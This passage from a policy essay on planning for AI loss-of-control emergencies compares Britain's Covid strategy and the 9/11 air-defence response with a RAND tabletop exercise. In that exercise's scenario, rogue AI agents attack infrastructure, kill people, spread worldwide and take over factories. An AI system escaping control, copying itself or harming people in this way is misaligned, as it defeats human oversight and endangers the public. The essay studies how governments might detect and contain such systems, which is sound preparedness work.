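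This approach could have failed just as badly in a severe influenza pandemic. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the Covid-19 pandemic began, told the inquiry that the approach was a much bigger error than choosing the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he had a motive to blame a doctrine he had inherited. But Thomas House, a professor of mathematical statistics with no such motive, told the Science Media Centre that the claim about preparing for the wrong disease made little sense to him. He thought it meant, at most, that the approach used against SARS, an earlier coronavirus, would have been better than the one used against swine flu.

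The main harm from Britain's pandemic strategy was that officials had not thought about measures they later needed, though nobody can say how many deaths it caused. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Covid inquiry that Britain had no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear idea of what it would achieve. The Treasury had no plan for one either, and its former head George Osborne said nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one. Between February and April 2020, British economic output fell by 25 per cent, partly because of the lockdown.

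The strategy also fits Clarke's description of a fantasy document quite well. Before the pandemic, Britain was widely regarded, at home and abroad, as one of the best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett says the right question would have been "prepared for what?", and that the country was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed updating. By then nobody had revised it for eight years, and the planned update would have been minor.

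Parts of the strategy were useful. Hallett commends its aims, which included protecting society and the economy as well as health. The strategy also acknowledged that responders would have to learn the characteristics of a new disease before they could judge its likely effects, and it included advice on hygiene and avoiding close contact. But the government abandoned the strategy without trying to adapt it, so most of this had little effect.

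Other preparations would have been more useful if anyone had connected them to the strategy. NHS England had a separate programme for small outbreaks of very dangerous diseases, in which it routinely tested people, traced their contacts and isolated them. Hallett concludes that planners could have prepared these systems to expand in a pandemic, and she received no adequate explanation of why they hadn't.

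Ministers therefore had to improvise with much less than the American controllers had. They could order people to stay at home, and did so on 23 March 2020, but they couldn't quickly create a national system for testing and tracing. Their response was drastic because they had no milder measures that worked on a large enough scale.

The UK's experience with Covid-19 is weaker evidence against planning in general than it first seems. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), Hallett says the strategy "was never in fact properly tested". An exercise on how to stop a virus, as well as how to cope with it, might have exposed the gap years earlier.

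Several senior officials concluded that Britain needed fewer detailed plans and more general capabilities. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, told the inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period". Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, said it was impossible to prepare a specific response for every eventuality. For loss of control, general capabilities would include experts who can analyse an unfamiliar AI system's activity and tools for finding copies of it. Hallett agrees that a strategy should be adaptable, but still wants officials to write one that covers a range of scenarios and sets out the costs and benefits of possible responses. Both plans and general capabilities are needed, because an expert who finds a rogue system still needs someone with the authority to disconnect it.

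### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran a RAND exercise to study how officials might behave if they didn't know what kind of event they were facing. Participants played the president's security advisers in four two-hour sessions, held over two months beginning in spring 2025.

The scenario began with a cyberattack that had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and participants had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, for no known reason.

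In the first half, participants favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected cause | Response that participants favoured | Part they saw for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
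| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

They thought these responses were mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to cooperate closely, so a plan for the wrong culprit could have started a war and left the AI agents free to spread. This is a more serious mismatch than Britain's, where the wrong plan mostly left officials without a good one.

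The detailed plan that participants asked for would still have been useful, because they would need to identify, track and shut down the compromised machines whoever was responsible. They thought the United States had neither worked out how to do this nor built the means. They also identified "no-regret" measures that made sense whatever the cause, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A plan that began with these measures could be useful before anyone had established the cause.

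Their other requests show how much would remain undecided. In all four runs, they wanted a back channel to China already in place for discussing a rogue AI agent. They asked for rules of engagement against a kind of opponent the country had never faced. In two runs, they wanted plans for communicating with the public but disagreed about what to tell people. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the response depended on.

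These findings deserve limited weight. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and only 17 were current or former government officials. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise partly to learn which plans participants thought the government needed, so it isn't surprising that participants asked for plans. The researchers also wrote the scenario and told participants the true cause halfway through, but a real committee could not count on being told.

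No group in the exercise had a plan to use, so it can't show whether one would have helped. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. If they were right, the plan they wanted could have become what Clarke calls a fantasy document. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups prepared plans and asking them for criticism. A harder test would be to give some groups a plan for the wrong event and compare their decisions with those of groups that had no plan.

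### What improvisation draws on

Disaster researchers often argue that responders need both planning and improvisation. In *Organizing for Emergency Management*, Gary Kreps (1991) argues that responders need improvisation to adapt as conditions change and preparation to stay clear and efficient. Webb and Chevreau (2006) make a similar case in *Planning to Improvise*, which stresses creativity and flexibility in a crisis. Mendonça (2007), in *Decision Support for Improvisation in Response to Extreme Events*, used the response to the attack on the World Trade Center to consider how technology could support people who have to improvise.

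On this view, planners gain a lot from making a plan, even if the document turns out to be wrong, because they learn what other organisations can do, which equipment exists and whom to ask. A small example comes from 11 September. The air defence sector was looking for American Airlines Flight 11, which it wrongly believed was still flying, when the military liaison at the Boston air traffic control centre suggested calling the Washington centre. During that call, at 9:34, the sector learned by chance that American Airlines Flight 77 was missing. The plane hit the Pentagon less than four minutes later, so the news came too late. But it was the military's only notice that the plane was missing, and the sector got it because someone whose job was to connect the military with air traffic control had suggested the call.

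The British experience shows that planning together can also spread mistakes. Officials and scientists had prepared for a pandemic for years and knew one another, but they shared the assumption that nobody could stop the virus. Hallett found that "groupthink" often undermined the advice ministers received. A loss-of-control plan written only by cybersecurity officials might have a similar weakness, because they would tend to imagine an attacker and might overlook a system that had become too useful to switch off.

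McConnell and Drennan (2006) are more cautious about planning. In *Mission Impossible?*, they argue that governments give low priority to events that seem unlikely, and that planners look for order in disorderly crises. Responsibility is also scattered among public, private and voluntary organisations. Exercises may then produce mostly symbolic readiness. They consider good preparation difficult but not impossible. All these difficulties apply to AI, where the government may depend on a private developer it has never practised with.

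Speed also limits how far the research on improvisation applies to AI events. People who improvise after an earthquake usually have days to correct their mistakes. In an AI event that did its main harm within six hours, responders might get only one or two attempts. They would need existing relationships more, because they couldn't form new ones in time, but they would also have less chance to notice that the plan didn't fit.

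### Which parts depend most on the scenario

The earlier discussion suggests that contacts depend least on how the event unfolds, authorities depend on it more, and technical options depend on it most. If that is right, planners should work on contacts first and be most doubtful of elaborate technical preparations.

The historical cases support it in part.

| Part of the plan | 11 September 2001 | The coronavirus in Britain |
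|---|---|---|
| Contacts | The Pentagon couldn't get the FAA onto its main conference call, which would have been a problem in any hijacking | The Treasury had a limited part in the planning because nobody expected a lockdown |
| Authorities | Officials knew who could order a shoot-down, but those people were hard to reach in time | Ministers could use legal compulsion as a last resort, but had not decided when they would |
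| Technical options | The fighter escort was useless, but landing all aircraft worked | Hygiene advice fell short, and contact tracing worked only on a small scale |

The best evidence for putting contacts first comes from the Pentagon's conference call on September 11. According to the 9/11 Commission, operators had equipment problems and trouble finding secure telephone numbers, so the FAA was missing for the first 48 minutes. The FAA representative who finally joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the decision-makers. A checked list with the right names would have helped whether the hijackers wanted ransom or planned a suicide attack.

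But a contact list can depend on the scenario too, because planners list the people they expect to need. British planners didn't expect to close most of the economy, so the Treasury had little reason to prepare for it. If AI planners think only of data centres, they may list cloud companies but leave out hospital managers. They can guard against this by listing the people who would have to deal with the consequences of each drastic measure, even if the measure seems unlikely.

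The ranking works least well for technical options. Officials drew up the 1971 air traffic plan for the Cold War, yet key procedures from it were useful thirty years later against hijackers. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, participants were willing to isolate suspect data centres before they knew the cause, whereas their approach to China depended entirely on the cause. A simple technical measure can therefore depend less on the scenario than a diplomatic contact does. The more widely useful measures stop activity without requiring anyone to understand it, because planes land and machines disconnect in much the same way whatever the reason.

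Such measures still do some harm, and how much depends on who relies on the thing being stopped. Even a simple measure designed for the event that occurs can misfire, as China's trading halt did. So planners might do better to rank individual measures than whole categories, and to begin with those that work without a diagnosis and do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

Planners can also prepare for their assumptions to be wrong. The American hijacking protocol rested on a few assumptions, which could have been written down. A loss-of-control plan could list its own, such as that the developer is cooperating, that the telephones work, that someone knows whose system it is, and that disconnecting the system does less harm than leaving it on. The list could also name who may depart from the plan if each assumption proves false. In 2001, a rule of this kind might have let the Cleveland controllers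 call the military themselves if headquarters had not decided within five minutes.
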